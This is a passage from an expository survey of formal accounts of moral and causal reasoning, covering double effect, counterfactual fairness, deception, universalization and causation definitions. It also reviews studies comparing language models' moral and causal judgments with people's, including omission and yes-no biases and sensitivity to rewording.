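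To apply any of these versions to an existing machine, we also need to know what it intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid a person. One car has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other complies with the doctrine, although both behave identically. They conclude that nobody can verify a system whose inner workings are completely hidden, since asking it about its intentions means trusting its answer. *CORDA* (2026), a set of moral tests for language models, raises the related worry that a model refusing to push the man may seem to follow a principle when it has only learned to avoid direct harm.

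### Counterfactual fairness

Unlike double effect, which compares two versions of an event, counterfactual fairness compares two versions of a person. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), by the computer scientist Matt Kusner and colleagues, calls a decision about someone fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group.

Let A be a protected attribute such as race or sex, X the person's other recorded features and Ŷ the system's prediction. For someone with A = a and X = x, the prediction is counterfactually fair if

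P(Ŷ = y under A ← a | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ = y under A ← a′ | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′. The condition after the bar is the same on both sides because both concern the same person. We use what we know about that person to infer the background variables, and then change only A.

One of Kusner and colleagues' examples is an insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red. Members of one ethnic group also prefer red, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. For illustration, let U measure how aggressively someone drives, let A = 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and let X measure how red the car is. Suppose that

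X = U + A,

and that the risk of an accident depends only on U. Take a member of the group whose car scores X = 3. The equation implies that U = 2, so if this driver had belonged to another group, the car would have scored 2.

| Prediction of risk | Actual driver, A = 1 | Same driver with A ← 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ŷ = X | 3 | 2 |
| Ŷ = X − A | 2 | 2 |

The first formula does not use ethnicity and is unfair. The second is fair because it uses ethnicity to remove the part of X that ethnicity explains. A system can therefore discriminate without using the protected attribute, and it may need that attribute to avoid discriminating.

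*Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) restates Kusner and colleagues' general result that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that A does not influence. U is such a variable here. Real insurers would first have to identify those variables, and they often know only part of the causal structure.

Fairness in this sense can reduce accuracy. In the example it does not, because the group has no more accidents than others. If its members had more accidents because they lived near worse roads, a fair prediction could not reflect that difference in risk. Kusner and colleagues argue that an explicit causal model at least makes this trade-off visible.

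### Can a model change someone's race?

The definition assumes that we can make sense of the same person with a different race or sex. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that this requires the person's other features to stay the same. Taken literally, that is too strong, because in the insurance example the colour of the car changes along with A. But U has to stay the same, which is still a large assumption. Someone's race can affect where they grow up, how teachers treat them and whom they marry. If all of that changes, it is unclear in what sense we are still talking about the same person, but holding it fixed leaves out much of how race affects people's lives.

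Kusner and colleagues reply in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) that structural equations give the question an operational meaning by treating it as an intervention on A. This makes the calculation precise but doesn't show that the result describes a possible life for that person.

A more modest answer changes only what the decision-maker perceives. Researchers can send employers identical job applications under names that suggest different ethnicities and count the replies. This is an ordinary experiment that doesn't require anyone to imagine a different person. However, it would miss any discrimination that had already affected the applicant's schooling, which is the kind Kusner and colleagues most wanted to correct. Their definition is most convincing where people broadly agree on how the attribute affected the recorded features, but it can't produce that agreement.

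### Deception

A false statement isn't always a deception. The speaker may believe it, or may not care whether anyone else does. Ward and colleagues proposed a definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) that excludes such cases. A speaker S deceives a hearer T about a statement φ if

- S intentionally causes T's decision,
- T believes φ, and φ is false, and
- S does not believe φ.

S doesn't have to say anything, since actions can mislead too. Both intention and belief are counterfactual conditions here, so the definition can apply to machines whose thoughts we can't inspect. T believes φ if T acts as though φ were known to be true, and would have acted differently on learning that φ was false. With d for what T actually does and d(φ) for what T would do on observing φ, this is

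d = d(φ) and d(φ) ≠ d(¬φ).

For intention, Ward and colleagues adapted Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, with T's decision as the outcome held fixed.

Their example is a war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats, and T then decides whether to attack. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. T wants to attack only a weak opponent, so it attacks only if S retreats.

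| What a weak S does | T attacks only after a retreat | T certain not to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defends | 2 | 2 |
| Retreats | 1 | 3 |

A weak S defends because this earns it 2 points instead of 1. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would do better to retreat, so S defends to prevent an attack. T would have attacked if it had known that S was weak, so T holds back because it falsely believes that S is strong. All three conditions hold, so S has deceived T. A strong S that defends does not deceive T, because T's belief is then true.

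The main difficulty is that T has a belief only if it affects what T does. Suppose a man on a train lies about his job to a stranger who would treat him the same way whatever he did for a living. Most people would say he deceived her, but under this definition she has no belief about his job. Ward and colleagues reply that her behaviour doesn't reveal what she believes.

One way to extend the definition is to count answering a question as a decision. If somebody asked her what the man did, her answer would depend on what she believed. This is a natural step for language models, since they mostly answer questions. But it means that whether someone was deceived can depend on which decisions the modeller includes.

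### What if everyone did that?

Universalization involves imagining a change in what many people do at once, whereas the rules so far involve a change to one event, one person or one decision. An act that does no harm on its own is wrong under this rule if it would do harm when everybody felt free to do it.

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues turned this idea into a model in *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment* (2020). Let n be the number of people who would want to do something, and let U(k) measure how well things go overall if k people do it. Put simply, the act is acceptable if

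U(n) ≥ U(0).

In an example with invented numbers, 20 people each catch 10 fish a day in a lake. A new hook lets a person catch two more a day. The lake can sustain up to five of these hooks, but with six or more the fish die out.

| People who would want the new hook | Change if one person uses it | Change if all who want it use it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +2 | +8 |
| 12 | +2 | −200 |

One fisherman with the new hook does no damage in either case. Universalization allows him to use it in the first case and forbids it in the second. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives him a degree of blameworthiness of 0 for the loss of the fish in both cases, if he is sure that nobody else will use the hook. The formula compares the world with and without his act, whereas universalization compares the world with everyone's acts to the world with nobody's.

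Levine and colleagues tested the model with stories of this kind, including one about a fishing hook. Participants judged the same act less acceptable when more people were interested in doing it, even though one person's act was harmless either way. Children's judgments followed a comparable pattern. Neither a fixed rule against the act nor a theory that people consider only the consequences of the single act can explain this. The stories concerned threshold problems, in which a few people can safely do something that many can't, so the results are weaker evidence about promises or lies.

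This test descends from Kant's demand that people act only on principles they could will as universal laws without contradiction. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, describe earlier attempts to program Kant's principle. Tom Powers considered using a logic of duties, rules with exceptions, or a growing set of principles kept consistent, but he implemented none of these approaches. Another team later encoded the principle in answer set programming. Levine and colleagues' version is easier to compute because it involves checking for a bad outcome rather than a contradiction.

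A familiar objection to universalization is that it forbids too much. If everyone became a dentist, nobody would grow food, yet becoming a dentist is not wrong. Levine and colleagues' model avoids this result by counting only the people who would want to take the action, and few people want to be dentists.

The choice of description is a harder problem. The fisherman could describe his action as "using the new hook while fewer than five others do", which everyone could do without emptying the lake. This may well be fair only if everyone had the same chance of getting one of the five places, but that condition comes from a principle of fairness that is not in the formula.

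### What the modeller has to supply

All four rules need a causal model to work out what would follow from the imagined change, and a baseline to compare with what happened. Much can depend on the baseline, as the choice of default in definitions of harm has already shown.

| Rule | Baseline | What the causal model has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Double effect | The harm doesn't occur, or the victim isn't there | Whether the good effect came about through the harm |
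| Counterfactual fairness | The same person in another group | Which features the protected attribute influences |
| Deception | The speaker's alternatives, with the hearer's decision fixed | What the hearer would do with true information |
| Universalization | Nobody does it | How many people would do it, and what would follow |

Berreby and colleagues wanted to shift the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program. Their program infers that pushing the man uses his death as a means, but a programmer first had to specify that a collision violates someone's right to life and that the push on its own is morally neutral.

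## Do language models judge cause and blame as people do?

A language model is a neural network that is trained on text and answers questions asked in words. Unlike Berreby and colleagues' program, it doesn't need a programmer to specify which events are morally bad. If it is given the story about the professor and the pens and asked who caused the shortage, it may well give the same answer as most people.

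A language model's judgments can match people's in three ways. The model may give the same verdict as most people. It may be sensitive to the same factors, so that its verdict changes when theirs would, for instance if professors were allowed to take pens. Or it may reason in a similar way, by considering what would have happened if Professor Smith had left the pen on the desk. Most of the evidence concerns verdicts, because they are the easiest of the three to compare and reasoning is the hardest.

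### 206 stories from psychology papers

In an early comparison, *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers. In 144 of them, including a version of the pen story, the question is whether someone or something caused an outcome. In the other 62, it is whether an act was morally permissible. Twenty-five people answered yes or no to each story. The researchers classed a story as "yes" if more than 60% said yes, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and ambiguous otherwise. They classed 75 stories as ambiguous.

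The researchers sorted the models' answers into the same three classes. GPT-4 agreed with people most often, but only on 43.1% of the causal stories and 41.9% of the moral ones. Answering "no" to every causal story would have matched people on 50 of 144 (34.7%), and calling every moral story ambiguous would have matched them on 29 of 62 (46.8%), more than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 did better on the moral stories where people largely agreed. When one story that people answered "yes" and one they answered "no" are picked at random from these, GPT-4 leaned more towards "yes" on the "yes" story about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For causal stories the figure was 61%.

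To find out which factors the verdicts depended on, two experts labelled the features of each story, such as whether somebody broke a rule. The effect of a feature is then

effect = average P(yes) in stories with the feature − average P(yes) in stories without it.

The proportion of people who called an event a cause was about 25 percentage points higher when the event was abnormal.

Models with similar overall scores could differ a good deal on this measure. Claude 1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with people on almost the same proportion of causal stories (36.1% and 35.4%). But Claude 1, like people and GPT-4, was more likely to pick out events that broke a rule, while GPT-3.5 Turbo was more likely to pick out ones that were merely unusual. People are generally more willing to permit harm as a side effect than as a means, but no model clearly showed this preference on the moral stories. GPT-4,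 GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 1 were much more likely than the other models to permit harm that would have happened anyway. Only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were, like people, less likely to permit acts that use physical force.

These estimates are rough because the stories come from many papers and differ in several ways at once. The apparent effect of one feature may be partly due to something else that tends to occur with it.

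To test whether models had misread the stories, Nie and colleagues asked them to explain 20 answers that differed from people's. GPT-4 got the facts right in all 20 explanations, while a smaller model got them wrong in 11. GPT-4's answers seem to have differed because it weighed the facts differently than people did.

### Dilemmas built from a causal diagram

A cleaner test varies one feature at a time. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) started from a causal diagram with three features, each with two options. The harm is either a means to something good or a side effect of it, it either depends on the agent or would have happened anyway, and the agent either does something harmful or fails to prevent the harm. This gives eight versions of every scenario. The researchers used GPT-4 to fill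 in the details for 50 scenarios, producing 400 stories.

In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which would close it to residents for a while. In one version, the park would stay open if she did nothing. In another, a city construction mandate would close it anyway. In a third, a colleague renovates the park and Noor doesn't stop it.

The researchers showed ten of the scenarios to 100 people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. People found the harm less permissible, and more likely to be intended, when it was a means and when it was avoidable. Avoidability had a larger effect on permissibility than being a means did (0.24 compared with 0.09). Both models' average ratings shifted in the same directions. Neither people nor the models clearly distinguished between acting and failing to act.

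Two models did distinguish means from side effects in these generated stories, which no model clearly did in MoCa, most likely because the stories state the distinction with phrases like "as a means to". GPT-4 couldn't reliably keep means and side effects apart when writing the stories, so the researchers had to generate the two kinds separately. A model may respond to a distinction much more easily when the story states it than when the model has to infer it from the events. People's ratings of intention and permissibility were also more closely related to each other than the models' ratings were.

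### A stronger bias towards inaction

People often prefer a harmful omission to an equally harmful act, a tendency called omission bias. It didn't show up in the mild dilemmas about Noor and others. But in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found it in more realistic dilemmas, and it was stronger in language models than in people.

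Their first study compared 285 people with models on 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). Nine of the dilemmas involved a conflict between self-interest and the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. In these, the models were more altruistic than people. The other 13 were moral dilemmas on topics such as assisted suicide and reporting misconduct. In these, the models were more likely than people to endorse doing nothing, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

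The but-for test treats acts and omissions alike. People distinguish between them to some extent. These models did too, but they gave the distinction more weight than people do, so their judgments can't substitute for people's.

In the second study, with 474 people, most models tended to answer "no" even when rewording the question reversed what "no" meant. The news site 404 Media illustrates this with someone who is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias tends to say no both when asked whether to leave the call to help and when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help. People didn't show this bias. In a third study, with 491 people, both biases reappeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

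Cheung, Maier and Lieder then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version Meta trained as a chatbot had both biases. The version without that training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. The biases therefore probably come from chatbot training, at least in this family of models.

### When "no" is not a verdict

A model that says no to both questions about the roommate has not really given a verdict. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, shows how to separate what a model favours from its preference for a word. Let p₁ be the probability that it favours helping when "yes" means helping, and p₂ the probability when "no" means helping. Then

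stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1 and bias = p₁ − p₂.

A model that always favours helping has p₁ = p₂ = 1, so its stance is 1 and its bias is 0. A model that always says no has p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1, so its stance is 0 and its bias is −1. Someone who asked the second model only one of the questions would mistake its answer for a firm opinion.

Huang asked ten models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3 Flash, about 20 moral dilemmas in many forms, for a total of 1.35 million questions. The largest bias was −0.91, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off, meaning that it did not write out intermediate steps before answering. Huang varied whether "yes" or "no" came first, and attributed −0.70 of this bias to the word itself and −0.21 to its position. With reasoning on, the bias shrank by about 0.70.

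Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased on yes-or-no questions (−0.08), but these hid a tendency to affirm whatever the question proposed. When the options were labelled A and B instead, that tendency measured +0.42, and the model leaned towards approving when asked whether it approved and opposing when asked whether it opposed. Newer models were not consistently less biased than older ones, though every component of the bias was small for Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning.

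The same models did take stable stances. Huang let them state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify them. Classifiers from two different companies agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and the classifications correlated well with the stances Huang had calculated from the models' numerical ratings (median correlation 0.87). Huang scored answers by whether they favoured weighing good and bad consequences or following a moral rule, and wasn't trying to compare models with people, so the results don't show whether the bias towards inaction persists in newer models.

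Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers. They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgments could not be upheld. MoCa relied on yes-or-no answers, so some of the disagreement it found between models and people may come from the form of the question.

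### Small changes in wording, large changes in meaning

A model's moral ratings should stay the same when only a label changes, but they should change when the meaning of a story does. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's across 464 moral scenarios. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the scenarios resembled text in the model's training data. They changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in each of 30 scenarios so that the meaning changed but the text looked much the same. 374 people rated either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

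| Original → reworded | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Left children alone in a hot car for two hours → two seconds | −3.35 → −1.87 | −3.90 → −3.65 |

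On the original scenarios, the four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99. On the reworded ones, the correlations fell to 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4o mini, 0.61 for Centaur and 0.64 for the version of Llama 3.1 that Centaur was made from. The rewording moved people's average rating of a scenario by 2.20 points, but GPT-4o mini's by only 0.42.

Part of the fall in the correlations may be a statistical effect. Some of the new scenarios are bizarre, such as one in which a person closes a lift door on an elderly mosquito. People's average ratings of these scenarios bunch near the middle of the scale, which tends to lower any correlation. But this bunching can't explain why GPT-4o mini rated freeing the guilty as just as admirable as freeing the innocent.

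This is the clearest case of models giving the same verdicts as people without being sensitive to the same things. It also matters for causal judgments, because experiments on the norm effect change a story in the same way, with a few words about who may take the pens. All four models are old, however, and newer ones may well respond to such changes.

### When it's your own family

Instead of changing what a story means, Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added details that are known to sway people. In one scenario, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers made the benefits of breaking the moral rule explicit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with someone close, such as the reader's own family. They had GPT-4o write these additions for 302 scenarios, checked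 them by hand, and measured

shift = P(break the rule, with the added detail) − P(break the rule, without it).

The study tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, with reasoning turned off. Nearly all became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that rarely broke rules in the original scenarios shifted about as much as the others.

A survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios found shifts in the same direction. The largest shift was for close relationships (12.2 points), followed by vivid suffering (10.5) and explicit benefits (8.3). For most models, explicit benefits had the largest effect.

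A model's agreement with people on the original scenarios also did not reliably indicate whether its judgments shifted as theirs did. GPT-4o mini gave the same verdict as people on 65% of the original scenarios, and OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, on only 35%. Yet OpenHermes's shifts correlated more strongly with people's for vivid suffering (0.61 compared with 0.50) and for explicit benefits (0.52 compared with 0.40). With 20 scenarios, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be distinguishable from zero, so these numbers are too imprecise to rank the models. A safer conclusion is that people and models both respond to such details, and that a model's score on the original scenarios is weak evidence of how it does so.

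### The same verdict with different motives

People judge an agent partly by what they think the agent wanted, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner needed a formula for intention. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) tests whether models that agree with people about someone's character also agree about that person's motives.

Wu and Dreher used a story in which a hospital doctor called Schmitt bills an insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In earlier research, two groups of 125 and 742 people had rated Bauer's character and motives from 1 to 6. Wu and Dreher asked five models the same questions and collected 200 answers from each model for every version of the story. Each time, they told the model to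 answer as a person of a given age and gender.

The table shows how much higher the average ratings were when Bauer reported the fraud than when Bauer kept quiet. The human figures come from the smaller group.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
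| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Wish to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

People and all the models judged Bauer more favourably for reporting the fraud and took it as a sign of duty. Every model also took it as a sign of a greater wish to help others, but people did not. People also inferred more hostility towards Schmitt, but three of the models did not.

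People who saw more hostility in Bauer rated Bauer's character lower, but this link was weaker or absent in four of the five models. People and models that agree about the original story might therefore disagree about one that gave strong evidence that Bauer was trying to ruin Schmitt, though Wu and Dreher didn't test this.

Even on character, the models agreed with people less closely than the correlations suggest. Each correlation between a model's ratings and people's rests on only four averages, one for each thing Bauer could do. Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.92 even though it rated Bauer almost the same for staying silent as for going to the newspaper (4.09 and 4.08). The models' answers also clustered at the top of the scale, which can weaken the apparent link between motives and character. All of these results come from one story about one kind of act.

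### Who should get the kidney?

Judgments of responsibility usually matter because they have consequences. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families about two patients who need the same kidney. Patient B drank heavily, smoked, took drugs or ate badly, and Patient A did none of these. Seven models ran both with and without reasoning, making 19 configurations. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of people in an earlier experiment.

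| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Patient B is responsible for the behaviour (1–5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| It would be unfair to decide by B's behaviour (1–7) | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Give the kidney to Patient A | 67.6% | 9.4% with reasoning, 24.7% without |

Most models opted to choose the recipient at random. Like people, they judged Patient B less responsible for the illness, and for missing out on the kidney, if B had given up the habit after the diagnosis, but they didn't base the allocation on that judgment. The few exceptions didn't match people either. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose Patient A, and GPT-5.4 mini gave the kidney to Patient B about 20% of the time, compared with 3.2% for people.

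Doctors and philosophers disagree about whether patients should be penalized for their habits in this way, so this may not count against the models. But even when a model assigns responsibility just as a person would, its recommendation differs from a person's most of the time.

The researchers also varied whether Patient B knew that the habit could cause kidney failure, didn't know but could easily have found out, or had no easy way of finding out. People's answers hardly changed. The models made little distinction between knowing and being able to find out, but held B much less responsible when B had no easy way of finding out. They were just as lenient when either a person or an AI system had told B that the habit was safe.

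Hosseini and colleagues conclude that access to information affects models' judgments more than people's. This may be true only of the kidney stories. When Kovacevic and colleagues asked people about Rose, who parked in a disabled space, they found the same pattern that the models showed in those stories. The models' judgments differed from those of one group of people but resembled those of another, so any comparison with "what people think" depends on which experiment is used.

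In two further sets of stories, the patient needed treatment for lung cancer or a hip replacement instead of a kidney. Smoking contributes to lung cancer, but in the hip story it only makes recovery harder, and the patient would have needed the operation anyway. The models held smokers much less responsible for the hip disease than for lung cancer, as a but-for test would imply. This shows that the models were sensitive to the causal facts, but without human answers to the same questions, it doesn't show whether they were as sensitive as people.

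### Can a model's written reasoning settle it?

Psychologists have studied how people reach a judgment by tracking their eye movements and changing what they imagine. For a language model, the obvious evidence is the text it writes before answering. Hosseini and colleagues read this text in cases where a model had rated Patient B highly responsible but still chose at random. In the large majority of these cases, the model first wrote that B was responsible, then set this aside in favor of fairness or equal treatment.

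That makes it unlikely that the models had overlooked B's responsibility. It is weaker evidence about how they reached the answer because, as Wu and Dreher point out, a model's explanation need not reflect what shaped its output. Writing out the reasoning does affect the result somewhat. Of the seven models that could run with reasoning on or off, five assigned more responsibility with it on, which mostly brought them closer to people's judgments, but they were no more willing to give Patient A the kidney.

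There is less evidence about causal judgments. In their survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) report that advanced models do very well on short questions about whether one thing caused another, but much worse when they have to rate how strongly each of several causes contributed in a longer text. Models also do very well on a standard test of counterfactual questions, but its questions typically change a single fact and ask what would have happened. Zhao and colleagues note that most tests score only the final answer, which makes it hard to tell why a model failed. It is equally hard to tell why a model succeeded. A model may be able to work out that the receptionist would have had a pen if Smith had left his on the desk, but not use this when it blames him.

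## How do models fail when the causal structure is ambiguous?

Many real disputes are harder than the pen story, where any reader can work out what would have happened if Professor Smith had left his pen on the desk. A report of a fire may mention a dropped match but not the faulty wiring, so readers have to guess what else could have started it. Sometimes everyone agrees on the facts, but different definitions of causation give different answers, as when two matches could each have burned the forest alone. And sometimes it is clear who did what, but not whether one person, everybody or nobody is at fault.

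Few tests separate these kinds of ambiguity. For instance, people split on 75 of MoCa's 206 stories, but a split vote doesn't show what they disagreed about.

### Causes that the story leaves out

In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than 20 language models questions that 48 students had answered in an earlier experiment. Each question concerns two independent causes of one effect, with examples from economics, sociology and the weather. The descriptions omit how often each cause occurs, how reliably it produces the effect and whether anything else could produce it. The questions therefore have no correct answers, and the responses show what people and models assume.

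The 11 questions ask for a probability from 0 to 100. One asks how likely the effect is when only one cause is present, for example, and another how likely one cause is when the effect and the other cause are both present. To summarise each set of answers, the researchers fitted a formula for the probability of the effect:

P(E) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m₁)^C₁ × (1 − m₂)^C₂.

C₁ and C₂ are each 1 if that cause is present and 0 if not. m₁ and m₂ measure how reliably each cause produces the effect, and b is the probability that something the story doesn't mention produces it. Subtracting b from the average of m₁ and m₂ measures how closely someone sticks to the stated causes. The table compares two imaginary reasoners, using invented numbers.

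| | Sticks to the stated causes (m = 0.9, b = 0) | Allows for others (m = 0.6, b = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the effect with neither cause | 0 | 0.20 |
| With one cause | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| With both causes | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| m − b | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| If one cause was present and the effect happened, probability that it would not have happened without that cause | 1 | 0.71 |

Most models scored higher than people on m − b, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the maximum of 1. A few models scored lower than people when they answered directly, because they predicted the effect even when neither cause was present. These models matched or slightly exceeded people's scores when asked to reason step by step.

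The last row of the table suggests why the assumption could matter for blame, although Dettki and colleagues didn't ask about it. If a story mentions one careless act and a bad outcome, a reader who rules out other causes will be certain that the outcome would not have happened without the act. A reader who allows for other causes puts that probability at 0.71 and so, on a counterfactual account, should blame the person less.

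People and models also differed in what psychologists call explaining away. If an effect has happened and we learn that one cause was present, the other cause becomes less likely because we no longer need it to explain the effect. People lowered their estimate of the other cause by about 10 percentage points, while most models lowered theirs by much more. Psychologists usually treat the small human adjustment as a bias, but some of the difference may follow from what people assume about unmentioned causes. If each cause in the table is present half the time, the first reasoner should lower the estimate by 48 points and the second by 21.

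When people knew nothing about the effect, they also thought one cause more likely if the other was present, although the task described the causes as independent. Unmentioned causes of the effect don't explain this mistake, which most models avoided. The human answers were therefore not just more cautious than the models' answers.

The researchers also made the questions harder to read by replacing meaningful names such as "interest rates" with random ten-character strings, or by adding irrelevant text, such as Latin filler or a sentence from another topic. With the irrelevant text, a single formula fitted the models' answers less well, especially when the names were also meaningless. Many models explained away less, and more of them treated the independent causes as connected. Step-by-step reasoning reversed much of these effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed in any condition, but the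 smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was much less consistent when it answered directly. The researchers had no human answers to the altered questions, so people may be just as easy to distract.

Neither the people nor the models received instructions on whether to consider causes that the description left out. A model that ignores these causes may be treating the question as a textbook exercise, in which the stated causes are the only ones. The results therefore show that people and models differ in their default assumptions, but not that models are unable to consider other causes when asked.

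A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat too many questions as open. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) tested models on 454 short cases written by experts. The models labeled each claim about what would have happened otherwise as "valid", "invalid" or "conditional", where "conditional" means that the answer depends on missing information. GPT-5.2 chose "conditional" for 92% of these claims. It rejected only 20% of the invalid claims, while the older GPT-4 Turbo rejected 75%.

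Chang then added a checker that wasn't given the right answers. It rejected any verdict that didn't follow from the model's own written reasoning and made the model try again. GPT-5.2 chose "conditional" less often, which suggests that it could have settled some of the cases it had left open. But the new attempts also came with an instruction to be highly sceptical and ignore hints from the user, which may have caused part of the drop. Chang reports no human answers to the same cases, so it is unclear how often people would have wanted more information.

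### Known facts, disputed causes

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine a bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and is refused. Let M = 1 if the applicant is a man and G = 1 if the applicant's credit is good. With F for failing a credit check and L for getting the loan, the equations are

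F = M × (1 − G) and L = M × (1 − F).

For Alice, all four variables are 0. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still refused her. If her credit had been good, the bank would have refused her without looking at it, so neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test. SHAP, a popular tool that divides a prediction among the features behind it, tends to give each about half the responsibility. The Halpern-Pearl definition lets us hold fixed that she did not fail a credit check (F = 0). A man who had not failed one would have got the loan, so her gender was the cause. Most people would probably agree, but a program that explains the bank's decisions will give one of three answers, depending on which method its designers chose.

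The Halpern-Pearl definition also runs into trouble when two stories share the same equations. In a well-known example, an assassin decides at the last moment not to poison a man's coffee. The man's bodyguard, who doesn't know this, adds an antidote that would have neutralised the poison. The man drinks the coffee and survives. Let R = 1 if the assassin refrains, D = 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote and S = 1 if the man survives. Then

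S = max(R, D),

and all three are 1. This is the equation for the forest that either match could burn down. Under the definition, each match is part of a cause of the fire, so the antidote must also be part of a cause of the man's survival. Yet it seems odd to give the antidote any credit, since there was no poison for it to neutralise.

*Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) concludes from examples like these that no definition of causation can rely on equations alone. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) had already proposed adding information about what is normal. The man would have died only if the assassin had poisoned the coffee and the bodyguard had not added the antidote. Poisoning is abnormal, so this possibility doesn't count, and the antidote is not a cause of the man's survival. The forest would have survived if neither man had dropped a match. Dropping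 no matches is more normal than what happened, so the matches still count as causes of the fire.

The philosopher Franz Huber wanted a single ranking of possibilities to represent both the equations and normality. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) represents them separately, because only the equations are objective. A language model therefore has to work out the equations from a story and also identify which events are abnormal, such as poisoning someone's coffee, even though the story may not include that information.

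Specialists don't agree on when to appeal to normality. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, examines seven definitions of causation that the philosophers Andreas and Günther published between 2020 and 2025. The definitions have to distinguish preemption from cases where an event only selects one of two routes to the same result, such as a signalman sending a train down one of two tracks that both lead to the station. Some of the earlier definitions do this by structure alone, while the latest ones use normality. Beckers argues that both approaches give verdicts on some variants of these cases that Andreas and Günther themselves should consider wrong. Beckers also proves that their newest definition, which they present as an alternative to counterfactual accounts, is equivalent to a counterfactual one.

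Another approach is to let the equations themselves leave some outcomes open. In the nondeterministic models that Beckers proposed in 2025, an equation can allow several values instead of exactly one. The definition of causation that goes with them considers simplified versions of a model, made by removing some of its arrows. In the bottle example, we can remove the arrow from Billy's hit to the bottle. The equation for the bottle then becomes

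BS = 1 if SH = 1; otherwise BS can be 0 or 1.

If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle might have survived, so her throw was a cause. Unlike the Halpern-Pearl definition, this reasoning doesn't require us to imagine that Billy's accurate rock missed. Beckers justifies simplifying the model by supposing that we aren't sure of all its details, so simpler versions might also be true.

Nondeterministic causal models are meant for outcomes that are really open. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, distinguishes these from outcomes that follow a fixed but unknown rule. In either case, a careful witness to a broken bottle would say that it "might" have survived, but an investigation could settle the question only if the outcome followed a rule.

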